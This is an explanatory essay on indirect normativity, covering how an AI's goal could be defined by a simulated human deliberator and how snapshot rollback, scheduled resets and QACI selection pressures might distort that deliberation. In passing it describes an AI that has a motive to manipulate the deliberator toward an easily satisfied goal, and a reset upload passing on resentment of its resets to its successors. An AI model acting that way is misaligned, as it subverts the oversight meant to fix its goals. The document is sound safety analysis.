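# Restoring earlier states of a simulated human deliberator, and what repeated restoration selects for

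## Simulated human deliberation and the idea of restoring an earlier state

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing the goal of an artificial intelligence (AI). Designers specify a process for finding the goal, rather than the goal itself, and have the AI pursue whatever that process would yield. The usual example, given in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Indirect normativity*, is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. In some proposals, the agent is a software simulation of a particular human, with a very long time to think. This simulated human is the *deliberator*, and the AI's goal is whatever the deliberator concludes.

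A person who thinks alone about hard questions for centuries might go mad, be persuaded by a gripping but bad argument, or slowly stop caring about things that mattered to them at the start. Unlike a biological mind, a simulated one can have its complete state saved as a *snapshot*. If the thinking later seems to have gone wrong, a *rollback* discards everything after the snapshot, and the simulation starts again from there.

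### Why define a goal by somebody's reflection

Nobody has a written account of the good that they would want a powerful AI to pursue to the letter, and moral philosophers show no sign of agreeing on one soon. If such an AI is built before they agree, its designers can guess, or they can hand the question to a simulated person, who can be given as much time to think as the designers choose. In *Indirect decision theory*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes a similar attitude to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He thinks the case for studying it today is weaker than people often assume, and he is not convinced that humans need to do it themselves rather than leave it to an AI.

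An obvious objection is that if people cannot work out what is good, there is no reason to expect a simulation of one of them to do so. The answer has to be that people fail mostly because they lack time and help. If the obstacle is something else, such as a bad habit of argument that the person will never give up, centuries of extra thought may just produce a longer defence of the same mistake.

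### Christiano's construction

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned this motive into a precise definition. He says that it does not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI, but that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously bringing about something terrible. Precision is useful even in a flawed proposal because it lets critics identify exactly where the proposal fails.

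The natural way to simulate a human deliberator would be an *emulation*, software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) relied on a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates suggested that it might be feasible by mid-century, but a forecast that old deserves little weight now. A simulated human can still be defined without a working emulation. *Superintelligence 21*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes collecting high-resolution data about a real human and specifying the virtual human mathematically, as the simplest system that would match the data.

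Simplicity is the criterion because countless systems match any finite record of a person's responses. For example, a giant table that lists the recorded responses followed by gibberish matches perfectly. But such a table is long, and the hope is that a description of the person's brain is shorter, since one mechanism accounts for all the responses.

Some people object that minds are too fragile for this, because a slightly wrong simulation would stop behaving like the person. In *What is paul-boxing?*, an online exchange about what to call the proposal, the proposal's author replies that if small errors quickly lead to bad predictions, then observations of people quickly rule out the erroneous models, which makes the right model easier to specify. That seems correct for errors that show up in the data. But it doesn't rule out a model that fits every observation of an ordinary life and then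 departs from the person three hundred years into a situation nobody has ever lived through.

The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes an environment in which the brain will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The environment has to be isolated, partly for quiet but also because the AI's goal depends on what the deliberator concludes. An AI with a channel into the simulation would have a motive to talk the deliberator into a goal that is easy to satisfy. A simulation that takes no input removes that channel, but a deliberator with a strong enough computer might still choose to model the outside AI and reason about it, and isolation does not prevent the AI from influencing the deliberator in that way.

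In *Superintelligence 21*, the deliberator has a very powerful computer and can also copy himself. His copies can divide the work and check one another's arguments, and after a while they may disagree. One person can thus become a research community whose members have the same childhood memories and possibly the same blind spots.

The last component is the output, which determines the AI's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is according to the goal. In the simple version, the deliberator reports a utility function, a rule that assigns such a number to every outcome. In a subtler version, the deliberator outputs a single number, which the AI then tries to make as large as possible. The AI can influence this number, even though it is the result of a fixed calculation, if the deliberator writes a calculation that contains a description of the world with the AI in it. The result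 then depends on what the AI does.

Let D be the recorded data, H the simplest program that matches D, and E the setting, including its computer. The AI's utility is U = E(H), which is whatever E outputs with H inside it.

A commenter on the post *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes the 2012 design because it is more agnostic about metaethics (what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true). The designers don't need a theory of metaethics because they leave those questions to the deliberator. The same commenter worries that people's moral views seem to depend a good deal on their surroundings and the status games they are playing, and that many people may want to freeze their views against further reflection. That worry applies here too, since a deliberator would bring such a wish into the simulation, and anyone judging whether the deliberator has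 gone wrong would bring it to that job.

In the later *What is paul-boxing?*, the author separates two of the proposal's ideas. He regards the first, modelling a boxed human from observed inputs and outputs, as mostly superseded. The second is "explicit" extrapolation, which means finding out what someone would conclude by asking what they would actually do in a favourable environment. Rollback belongs with explicit extrapolation, because specifying the person better would not stop them from going mad.

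### A goal that nobody has to compute

The definition doesn't require anyone to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U with the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. The comparison is apt because that number can also be estimated closely without listing any primes. The prime number theorem puts it at about one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers up to that limit, with an error of roughly one part in 10^30.

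An AI with the goal U would be in a similar position. It could watch and question living people to learn a good deal about what such a person would be likely to conclude. Early on, it might know little more than that the deliberator would not want everybody dead in the meantime, but even that would rule out many actions.

There is no equivalent of the prime number theorem for predicting what a person would conclude. An AI with enough skill to gain power might still be too poor at abstract reasoning to infer anything from the definition. Or it might find no shortcut and run the whole simulation, which could consume enormous resources before the AI did anything the deliberator wanted. If the AI used an approximation instead, the designers would have to specify what counts as a valid approximation to several centuries of someone's thought.

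In rollback, the *overseer* is the person, group or fixed rule that decides whether to keep a stretch of deliberation or discard it. If engineers run the simulation, the overseer can be a committee that watches it and reacts to things no one foresaw. If the simulation exists only as a mathematical definition, no committee can watch it, so the overseer must be part of the definition, either as a fixed rule or as another simulated person assigned that role.

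So the designers must write every instruction beforehand. For example, an instruction might tell the system to test the deliberator at the end of each simulated decade and, if the deliberator fails, to go back to the state of ten years earlier, change the opening message, and continue. Changing the message matters because a deterministic program that restarts from the same state with the same inputs repeats itself exactly. In this example, the decade is a *run*, one stretch of deliberation from a snapshot to the next review or to the end. The test is the *reversion criterion*. The ten years are the *rollback depth*, the distance back from the suspected failure to the snapshot.

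A simulation specified only by a person, a setting, a computer and an output does not include an overseer or an instruction of this kind. A deliberator who can copy himself could arrange something similar inside the simulation by appointing one copy to watch another. Otherwise, the designer has to build it in. The idea of deliberately restoring a saved mind to preserve its values comes from elsewhere.

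### Saved minds as workers

Shulman writes about an economy in which emulations do most of the work, not about how to define an AI's goal. He claims that competition there would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Much of their advantage comes from saving, copying and deleting minds at will.

Human productivity varies widely with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state regularly and find the moment of peak productivity. Whenever a short task came in, the employer could start a copy from that moment and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take, say, less than an hour. For a longer job, the employer would let the worker learn the relevant material first, then take a new snapshot and make copies from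 it.

The same procedure can produce emulations with trustworthy motives. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same loyalties, and testers could get a clear picture of them by giving copies exhaustive psychological examinations, putting them in staged situations, and inspecting the software directly. Copies could still undergo *value drift*, a gradual change in what a mind cares about, as they have different experiences. Shulman suggests that members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state before their values diverge. He imagines whole armies and bureaucracies staffed this way, and recognizes that they could enforce a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. He would also revert treaty inspectors to saved states, so that a country could let them in without fear that they would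 use what they learned to attack it.

In his educational experiments, by contrast, experimenters would try various teaching techniques on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers to build the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could do the same with alterations to the emulation software, most of which would probably leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. Here the saved states are starting points for a breeding programme rather than a means of keeping a mind unchanged, and the mind changes with each generation in whatever direction the test rewards.

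Whether people would agree to live like this may depend on whether they think they would survive a restoration. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the target faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Someone who holds the first view might regard a restart from last night's snapshot as no worse than forgetting an evening, while someone who holds the second would call it killing and have every reason to resist. Shulman notes that the survey asked about a single successor, not about copies who exist side by side.

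The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that value sharing is so easy. He argues that relying on brief copies of one central emulation could greatly reduce innovation, because copies that adapt to different tasks learn things that no one can easily merge back into a single mind. He also thinks it far from obvious that a large mind's values can be separated from the rest of it. Hanson is writing about an economy, but both points apply to a deliberator, and the second is more troubling. The purpose of long reflection is to learn things that might rightly change what one cares about. If values can't be separated from understanding, nobody can restore the old values while keeping the new understanding.

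### Resetting on a schedule, rolling back on suspicion

A toy design that people discussed online in the same period is meant to preserve the understanding despite the resets. An upload of a brilliant and ethical scientist runs at very high speed, with the mission of making the world friendly. It is reset to its original state every subjective hour and can leave notes for its successor only as a virtual book or library.

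Hourly resets are attractive because a stable and thoughtful person in calm surroundings seldom changes values much in an hour, and certainly has less opportunity to do so than in a thousand years. However, each successor needs time to read the notes left by earlier ones. Suppose the scientist reads thirty pages an hour, writes three pages an hour, and reads all the existing notes before adding to them. The first few successors make good progress, but after 22 resets the notes are 27 pages long and take 54 minutes to read. They never exceed thirty pages. These figures are invented, and a sensible scientist would condense the notes or make an index, but each successor can still build only on what it has time to absorb. Lengthening the interval to a week would allow more time for reading and writing, but would also give the scientist's values more time to drift.

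The notes can also pass on what the reset is meant to remove, because a reset restores the scientist but leaves the notes unchanged. If an hour's thinking leads the scientist to resent the resets, the next scientist wakes with the original loyalties and finds a persuasive case against the resets, perhaps with a plan, in the book on the desk.

Still, unlike rollback, this design uses a *scheduled reset*, in which the deliberator restarts at a fixed interval, whether the past hour ended in a moral breakthrough or in nonsense. The schedule favours ideas that a person can reach in an hour and write down briefly, but it takes no account of whether anybody likes them, so an overseer's opinions can't influence the reset. Shulman's fresh copies, replaced after a short period of work, follow the same pattern, but his experimenters depart from it when they look at the results and then choose which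 copies to keep.

Rollback is meant to undo *corruption*, a change in the deliberator's thinking that ought not to count, such as madness or manipulation, while preserving legitimate changes of mind. Elapsed time can't distinguish the two, so rollback has to depend on content, and a person or rule has to examine what the deliberator now thinks and how they came to think it. Value drift may be either kind of change. If a person slowly comes to care about the suffering of insects, their judgment may have deteriorated or they may have learned something.

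The overseer can also roll back a run that was in fact sound, which is a *false alarm*. There is little reason to expect false alarms to fall evenly on all conclusions. If they did, they would do little more than waste simulated time. Suppose the deliberator comes out of two centuries of honest thought with a moral view that the overseer finds repugnant. From the outside, this looks much like the result of madness or manipulation. The overseer has no independent copy of the right answer to compare it with, since the deliberator would not be needed if one existed. So the overseer orders a rollback. The next run may reach the same view and be rolled back too, and so may the one after that, until a run reaches a conclusion the overseer finds acceptable.

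The *acceptance rate* for a given kind of run is the share of those runs that the overseer keeps. If the rate is higher for some conclusions than for others, repeated rollback exerts a *selection pressure*, making the favoured conclusions more common among the surviving runs than among all runs. This can happen even if the overseer is honest and doesn't know which conclusions the procedure favours. The designer wanted a person's considered judgement rather than the opinions people hold today, and added rollback as a safeguard against madness. But if rollback depends on what the deliberator concludes, it can also select for particular conclusions, and the procedure may return today's opinions as if they were the result of several centuries of reflection.

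## Deciding whether a rollback helps, and how far back to go

Rollback can push the result towards the overseer's own opinions, so it should at least repair something the deliberator would not have repaired alone. The clearest case is a breakdown, where the deliberator won't improve the answer by continuing, such as when they have become delusional or have spilled coffee on the keyboard and submitted gibberish that the AI takes as its goal.

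In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2015) describes two less obvious failures. Someone who believes in both preserving human cultures and individual freedom has to strike a difficult balance between them. They can escape the difficulty at any moment by dropping one of the beliefs, and are then unlikely to take it up again. Someone exploring a possible future world might also become so enamoured of it that they overwrite every objection they had.

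### Reflection that stops too early

Armstrong traces both failures to the way reflection ends. A person seeking *reflective equilibrium* adjusts their general principles and their particular moral judgements to each other, and stops when they feel no further urge to change anything. At that point they judge the finished morality only by its own standards. They started from their original intuitions, but the stopping rule doesn't refer to those intuitions, and the process could stop in many places.

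A mistake does limited harm if it leaves the person dissatisfied with their own views, because they keep thinking and may find it, but it is permanent if it happens to leave them satisfied. Errors therefore tend to end reflection too soon, and in a long process the early ones most affect where it ends.

In a made-up example, a deliberator has a 2% chance per century of dropping a particular value by mistake, and no chance of recovering it. The value has an 82% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 13% chance of surviving ten thousand. If the deliberator were as likely to recover the value as to lose it, the chance that it held the value at any given time would never fall below half. Most of the damage comes from the loss being permanent, and giving the deliberator more time makes it worse.

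Armstrong doesn't discuss rollback, but his argument implies that never rolling back also selects among views, so leaving the deliberator alone is not neutral. It favours the views that people find hardest to abandon once they hold them. A single simple principle that explains away all its rivals may be harder to abandon than a true but untidy view.

Still, views that stick aren't always traps. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races and then gives up the distinction. That person has lost part of their morality, and one hopes the loss is permanent. Another commenter points out that Westerners have largely stopped honouring their ancestors, although the practice is roughly consistent with their other values. It is expensive, and the dead can't object when it stops. If a simulated deliberator made that change, I doubt many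 overseers would know whether to restore a snapshot.

A designer who wants rollback is treating the deliberator as an instrument for finding out what is good, even if the AI's goal defines the good as whatever the deliberator concludes. If that definition were literally true, no deliberation could end too early. A commenter under Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of a related debate, quotes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch. Charging the watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Rollback is like charging the battery, because it is worth doing only if the deliberator's conclusion can be wrong.

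Armstrong's remedies include preventing errors in the process, specifying the right values beforehand, staying close to the starting point, and working out what bad endings look like to avoid them. Rollback keeps the deliberator closer to the starting point, but it requires someone who can recognize a bad ending, and Armstrong concedes in the comments that defining a legitimate change is the hard part.

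### Failures that come back

Let *p* be the chance that the present run has gone wrong, given everything the overseer has seen, and *f* the chance that a new run from the chosen snapshot will go wrong. Even when the present run has clearly failed, restoring the snapshot improves the odds only if *f* is smaller than *p*. If one run in five goes wrong, and the overseer is 90% sure that this one has, a restart cuts the chance of failure from 90% to 20%. With no evidence about the present run, *p* equals *f*, and a restart only causes delay.

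A random failure depends on accidents, such as a bad week or the order in which the deliberator read two books, so another run may well avoid it. A systematic failure recurs from the same snapshot because its cause is still there. The deliberator may have a weakness for a certain style of argument, or the setting may be unbearable for any human, such as three centuries without a stranger to talk to. Going back further removes neither cause, but it helps if the trouble began before the snapshot, because an older snapshot might not contain it.

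An overseer can get some evidence about whether a failure is systematic by restarting several times under slightly different conditions. If ten runs in a row fail in the same way, the failure is probably systematic. Even if each run had a 70% chance of failing, ten failures in a row would happen less than 3% of the time. But ten runs that reach the same strange conclusion may also have found something true. Ten people who correctly add up the same column of figures will also agree, so the overseer can't tell from agreement alone whether the conclusion is wrong.

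Repeated rollbacks work poorly when the failure is systematic. If 99 runs out of 100 succumb to an argument, the overseer will need about a hundred attempts to get one that doesn't, and that run may have avoided the argument for a trivial reason, such as the deliberator never getting to the subject. It would be better to change the setting or choose a different person.

### Short stretches joined by messages

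Another approach is to keep each stretch of deliberation so short that the deliberator has hardly any opportunity to go wrong. The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) does this. Tamsin Leake proposed it, and Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, formalized it mathematically.

Before the AI starts, a person sits down at a computer that has just generated a large file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte. After a fixed interval, say a day, the person sends back a file. The random file, called the "question", is a label that lets a mathematical definition pick out that person on that day from everything else in the universe. The person isn't expected to make sense of it. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have sent back if the file had instead contained something else, such as a request for a good goal, padded to the same length.

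A day is not long enough to work out what is good, so the person may reply with a mathematical expression that contains another question to themselves on that same morning. If A(q) is the reply to question q, the first reply might contain notes, n₁, and an instruction to use A(n₁). The second reply might improve the notes to n₂ and call A(n₂), and so on until a reply gives a goal without calling A again. Every copy in the chain is the same person on the same morning, and only text passes between them. The person could also ask for fifty chains, each with a different opening prompt, and have one more copy compare the results.

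The formal definition covers many hypotheses about the physical world and gives simpler ones more weight. In each, it locates the question, replaces it with another of the same length, and finds the reply in the future of the altered world. A signature computed from the reply and the question helps to identify the right file. The eventual output is a rule that scores every action open to the AI between 0 and 1. The definition might still locate the wrong thing. *QACI*, a post on that problem, distinguishes accidental errors, which would give garbled results, from those a hostile agent causes by filling the world with convincing fakes.

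QACI is a scheduled reset, so no overseer can favour one conclusion. The interval is also over before the AI starts, so the AI can't interfere with the real person during it. Unlike the scientist with the hourly resets, successors don't have to read everything their predecessors wrote, because the notes can include working software such as a search tool.

No one could read a gigabyte of plain text, about 170 million words, in a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for sixteen hours gets through 240,000, or about one part in seven hundred, and has no time left to think. What the person sees therefore depends on the index, the summary and the first page, all of which earlier copies wrote. A slant in the summary could influence thousands of successors who never read the text it summarizes.

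Drift can move into the messages in this way, as it could into the scientist's notes. Each reader's original values are a real check, because each day's reader has to be persuaded again of any conclusion that would have appalled the person on the first morning. But a long series of notes can lead to such a conclusion in small steps, each of which looks reasonable to a reader who takes the previous one as settled.

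Armstrong's argument also applies to the chain. Suppose one copy in 10,000 writes a message so persuasive that all but one reader in 100,000 pass it on. In the long run, about ten copies in eleven will be under its influence. Giving a thousand copies the same question in slightly different words, and ignoring garbled replies, would deal with the spilled coffee. It would help much less against a persuasive message, because all thousand readers are the same person with the same weaknesses.

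Short stretches also rule out some kinds of learning. Nobody can find out in a day what it is like to have lived by a principle for thirty years. A designer who thinks moral insight consists mostly of arguments will not mind much, and may reasonably prefer QACI to rollback. If the designer thinks moral insight also takes experience, they will want longer runs and will then have to decide how to restore them.

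### What to save, how often, and how far back

A rollback has to restore the deliberator's notes, computer files and surroundings as well as his brain, because they can all preserve the results of a bad run. If he has made copies of himself, restoring only one of them leaves that copy with colleagues who remember conversations he never had and who may persuade him again. Engineers of distributed computer systems face a similar problem, called the domino effect, in which restoring one machine to an earlier state forces them to restore the machines it had exchanged messages with, and sometimes everything back to the beginning. A designer can avoid this by saving the whole simulated world at a single instant.

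How often to save depends on whether anybody runs the simulation. If it exists only as a definition, nothing needs to be saved, because an instruction can refer to "the state at the start of year 312" and the calculation determines what that state is. In a real simulation, storage might matter. The engineers could thin out the older snapshots, keeping ones roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 years old, and so on up to 512. Ten snapshots would then cover five centuries, and the overseer would never have to go back much more than twice as far as necessary.

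The harder choice is how far to roll back, because corruption starts before anyone notices it. Suppose that, once a deliberator has gone wrong, the overseer has the same chance of noticing each year and takes 20 years on average to notice. Going back 20 years from discovery then reaches a sound state only 63% of the time. Going back 40 years raises this to 86%, and 60 years to 95%. But going back 60 years also discards an average of about 41 years of sound thinking.

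A rollback that is too shallow can also mislead the overseer. If the corruption began 60 years ago and the snapshot is only 10 years old, every restart produces the same failure, so the person or the setting seems to be at fault. Older snapshots are worth trying before drawing that conclusion. An overseer who tries snapshots 10, 20, 40 and then 80 years old will reach a clean state on the fourth attempt, after re-running a tolerable total of 150 simulated years.

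An overseer can easily misuse the rule "keep going back until the problem disappears," either in bad faith or by honestly mistaking an unwelcome insight for a problem. Deeper rollbacks also produce a wider range of conclusions for the overseer to accept or refuse, because early differences have the largest effects. A fixed sequence of depths, written down before the first run, at least prevents the overseer from choosing whichever snapshot seems most promising.

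### Restarting a mind that would repeat itself

A deterministic deliberator restored to the same state and given the same inputs will make the same mistake again. Random-number generators in the simulation don't prevent this if the snapshot is complete, because it includes their state. For the rerun to go differently, someone has to choose something to change.

The least intrusive option is to give the random-number generator a new starting value, or *seed*, which might alter only the timing of a few simulated nerve cells. Although nobody could tell from the seed alone which moral opinion it favors, anyone who can try seeds in private can still steer the outcome. If a conclusion turns up in one run out of a thousand, a person who tries 3,000 seeds has a 95% chance of finding it, and can then present that seed as an innocent choice. The designers could prevent this by using a public rule to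 fix the whole list of seeds in advance, much as cryptographers take constants from the digits of π to show that they haven't picked them for a hidden purpose.

Changing what the deliberator reads or hears has a larger and more predictable effect. It may be the only thing that works against a systematic failure, but it also gives whoever writes the message far more influence. Consider a deliberator who became convinced that nothing matters except pleasure, and whom the overseer rolled back. The restored deliberator could receive:

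- no message, in which case they may walk straight into the same argument
- the bare fact that this is, say, the fourth attempt, which warns them to be careful without telling them about what
- a description of the failure, which will put them off the conclusion even if it was correct
- their own notes from the discarded run, which preserve the work but may contain the argument that captured them

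A summary by the overseer is probably the easiest option to abuse, even though it looks like a sensible compromise, because the overseer decides which of the deliberator's reasons to include and how foolish to make them sound. Even telling the deliberator only the number of attempts isn't entirely neutral. On learning that this was the fortieth, most people would start to wonder what they keep saying that somebody dislikes, and might try to guess what would satisfy the overseer.

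It would be fairer to ask the deliberator at the beginning, before anything has gone wrong, what they would want to hear after a rollback. The designers could then use that wording every time and change only the number. QACI goes further. Each new question contains the previous copy's notes, so no run is an exact repeat, and the deliberator writes the part that changes.

### What the restored person no longer knows

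A philosophical debate about well-being offers a closer parallel to a restored deliberator. According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind these theories, that a person's good must be connected in some way to what motivates them and that well-informed motives are better than ignorant ones. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, asked how anybody could become that well informed.

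Sobel's argument rests on two claims, as Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson explain in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013). A person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. An adviser who remembers every previous life will therefore misjudge the later ones. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives the example of somebody who lives through 1963 again and again, and who would be shocked by the news of President Kennedy's assassination only the first time. Sobel thinks the most plausible remedy is amnesia: the adviser lives each life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

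A rolled-back deliberator forgets the discarded runs and, unlike Sobel's adviser, who eventually remembers and compares all the lives, never gets those memories back. Only the overseer, who watched from outside, can compare the discarded runs with the one that survived. Some of what is lost might be valuable because of the error. A person who was a fanatic for ten years and then thought their way out may understand fanaticism better than someone who was never tempted, and a prompt rollback prevents a deliberator from getting that far.

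The designers could copy Sobel's last step and return the memories of every run at the end, but his objections to that step would apply here too. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like having lived it, so the adviser might still be unable to judge it fairly. The procedure might also drive the adviser mad. Requiring an adviser who stays sane may not solve this, because perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them would break down. In that case, an overseer who keeps restarting until somebody copes will end up with a very unusual version of the person.

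Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and she rejects even the version in which the adviser experiences the lives firsthand. According to Murphy (1999), she also doubts that such an altered self would have authority over the actual person. Her worry gives rollback some support, since frequent restoration keeps the deliberator recognizably like the person who agreed to take part. But it does this by removing experiences that might have improved their judgement, so a designer can't fully satisfy Rosati and still get the benefit of a thousand years' experience.

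Campbell defends the amnesia procedure for the narrower job of ranking lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside. His adviser can relive any two lives as often as necessary and compare them, with two points for a win and one for a tie. Campbell thinks different advisers would mostly agree, because each life already has its degree of satisfaction and they only have to notice it. That seems plausible for satisfaction, but it doesn't help much with a deliberator, who first has to decide what matters. Campbell also accepts that an adviser might not want the most satisfying life for the actual person if it turned out to be a serial killer's.

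His discussion does suggest a good use for snapshots. He observes that an ice cream may get a lower rating after mint chocolate chip than after something nasty. Judgments of arguments may depend on order in the same way. The designers could restore one snapshot several times, present the same arguments in a different order each time, and see whether the deliberator's conclusion changes. They would learn from every run and wouldn't have to reject any.

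Whether written records can make up for lost memories depends on a disagreement that Gwern describes in a survey of replies to Sobel. Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that an adviser could assess a life perfectly well from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. If he is right, a careful record of the discarded run contains nearly everything the restored deliberator needs, but if Sobel is right, the record leaves out what only experience could supply. Beaulieu, in another thesis, replies to Rosati that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate several viewpoints at once, which would be a reason to enlarge the deliberator's memory instead of erasing it.

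Gwern replies that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, a standard no moral system could meet. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly argue that a method for finding out what people value can be useful without being perfect, while a definition of value has to be right in every case. This somewhat lowers the standard a deliberator has to meet, but a powerful AI that treats the deliberator's output as its goal will pursue the mistakes in it as fully as the rest.

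Muehlhauser and Williamson prefer to avoid amnesia altogether. Their model, taken from Bostrom, simulates several versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament that votes and trades. Nobody has to forget anything, although no member will have the experience to compare their own life with all the others. Someone would still have to identify corruption and decide which versions are fit to serve. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of the possible paths drive the person insane, choosing members at random could lead to insane members deciding the vote.

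## Setting the test that triggers a rollback

An overseer who restores snapshots has to recognize when the deliberator has gone mad, just as anyone who appoints a parliament of saved selves has to recognize and exclude the mad ones. The test for a rollback can be based on the deliberator's state of mind, the process that led to a conclusion, or the conclusion itself.

Courts face a similar problem when an adult makes a choice that everyone around them thinks is terrible. In the 1990s the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, considered whether to judge people's ability to decide for themselves by their status, such as having a mental illness, by the outcome of the decision, or by how they make it. The Commission preferred the last and objected that judging people by outcomes amounts to demanding conformity. Parliament broadly followed this advice in the Mental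 Capacity Act 2005, under which nobody may infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. Designers can borrow from the Act, although it deals with single decisions rather than centuries of thought.

### Tests of the mind

Suppose that at the end of every simulated decade the deliberator answers twenty factual questions testing memory, arithmetic and elementary logic, and that five or more mistakes count as a failure. A healthy deliberator who gets 95% of such questions right fails about once in 400 tests, while one who has deteriorated to 60% fails 95% of the time. Over five centuries, or fifty tests, the healthy deliberator has a 12% chance of failing at least once. If the overseer always asks a second set of questions before acting on a failure, the chance of a false alarm over that period falls to about one in 3,000, and the deteriorated deliberator still fails both tests 90% of the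 time. These figures are invented, but the advice to retest holds for most tests that are easy to repeat.

Questions like these detect confusion, memory loss and faults in the simulation software. They are of little use for detecting fanaticism, because fanatics can still do arithmetic, and a severely depressed person may also pass.

To catch those conditions, a designer would have to add signs of mental illness, which leave more room for opinion. Psychiatrists don't usually call a belief delusional if the person's community shares it, but a deliberator who has spent two centuries alone has no community, except perhaps their own copies. Such signs would also be much easier to turn against dissidents than an arithmetic test would be. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia whose supposed symptoms included a wish to reform society.

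Even a logic question can trigger a rollback over an honest change of mind. A few serious philosophers believe that some contradictions are true, and a deliberator who came to agree with them might give the "wrong" answer. The designers can avoid this by asking for the standard textbook answer, because a person whose mind is working well can still report a view they no longer hold.

The Mental Capacity Act combines two tests of this kind. The functional test concerns whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, and communicate a choice. The diagnostic test requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A commentary from Dignity in Care calls the diagnostic test true but unhelpful because it seems to cover every possible reason for being unable to decide. It would help even less with an emulation, since every change of opinion, good or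 bad, is a change in the simulated brain, and finding such a change does not show impairment.

### Tests of the process

Engineers who run a simulation can keep a complete record of what the deliberator read, heard and did. Suppose the deliberator agreed at the start that no text may enter from outside, and that any change to a basic moral principle must wait a year while a copy of the deliberator argues against it. The record shows that in year 140 the deliberator adopted a new basic principle three days after a rousing speech by another copy. The overseer can see that the deliberator broke the rule requiring a one-year wait without knowing what the principle is about.

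This breach doesn't require a rollback, because the deliberator can still wait out the year and hear the objections. But the deliberator can't unread a text smuggled in from outside, so the natural remedy is to restore a snapshot from before it arrived.

Process tests catch leaks, haste and bullying by other copies. They miss every mistake the deliberator makes while following the rules, such as dropping one of two conflicting values in good faith. A legitimate change of mind can also fail these tests. Someone who decides in year 80 that argument is a poor way to learn about ethics, and spends the next decade in silence, will break any rule that requires debate.

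Manipulative sources are also hard to define, because a good teacher chooses words for their effect too. One comment under *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* suggests caring less about where moral change ends up than about how it happens, and adds that nobody should optimize events to drift faster than people's valuations of them. An overseer could therefore look for influences designed to change the deliberator's views before the deliberator could judge the change. This test fits a propagandist fairly well, but it could miss a patient manipulator who works slowly over the three hundred simulated years available.

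### Tests of the conclusion

Suppose the deliberator rates 200 moral statements from 0 to 100 at the start and again at each review, and fails if the average rating has moved by more than 15 points. Over the years, the deliberator comes to think that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and changes the rating of every statement about animals by 80 points. If 20 of the 200 statements concern animals, the average moves by 8 points and the deliberator passes. If 50 do, the average moves by 20 points and the overseer rolls the deliberator back. The same change of view can therefore pass or fail depending on how many statements about animals the questionnaire's author included.

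If the overseer compares each review only with the previous one, slow drift never fails the test, but comparing every review with the first day means that honest thinking eventually fails it. Suppose honest thinking moves the ratings by about 5 points a decade and the limit is 15 points. If the movements all go in one direction, the deliberator reaches the limit in thirty years. If they go in unrelated directions, the distance from the start grows roughly with the square root of time and reaches the limit in ninety years. Either way, a deliberator who is supposed to think for five hundred years would fail within the first century through honest thinking alone.

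The philosophy post *Choosing for changing selves I* illustrates the underlying problem using the example of someone deciding whether to have a child. Parenthood may well change what they value, so their present values could favour one choice and their later values another, and it isn't obvious which should count. Using distance from the starting point as the test gives priority to the earlier values without justifying that choice.

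Such a test catches gibberish and the occasional monstrous answer, but it misses every failure that leaves the original opinions in place. For example, a deliberator who is too frightened to think and repeats what they believed on the first day gets a perfect score.

Designers may still want to block a few conclusions outright, such as that an AI should torture everyone forever. This amounts to specifying part of the goal directly. It makes sense only where they trust their own judgement more than several centuries of someone's reflection, which is probably rare.

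### Consulting an earlier version

A questionnaire gives the deliberator no chance to explain. The overseer could instead restore an early snapshot of the deliberator and ask that less-informed version about the later one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give this idea its fullest treatment in *AGI and Lock-in*, which addresses a different problem. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years. They do not recommend this, and they warn that their methods would reduce good changes of values along with bad ones.

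A simulated mind can change as it learns, even if the computer stores its data almost without error. Finnveden and colleagues list the usual causes of changing values in humans: ageing, bodily conditions such as hunger, social pressure, and new information or arguments. The designers of a simulation can hold the deliberator's age and bodily condition constant and limit social pressure. They can't remove new information and arguments without defeating the purpose of having a deliberator.

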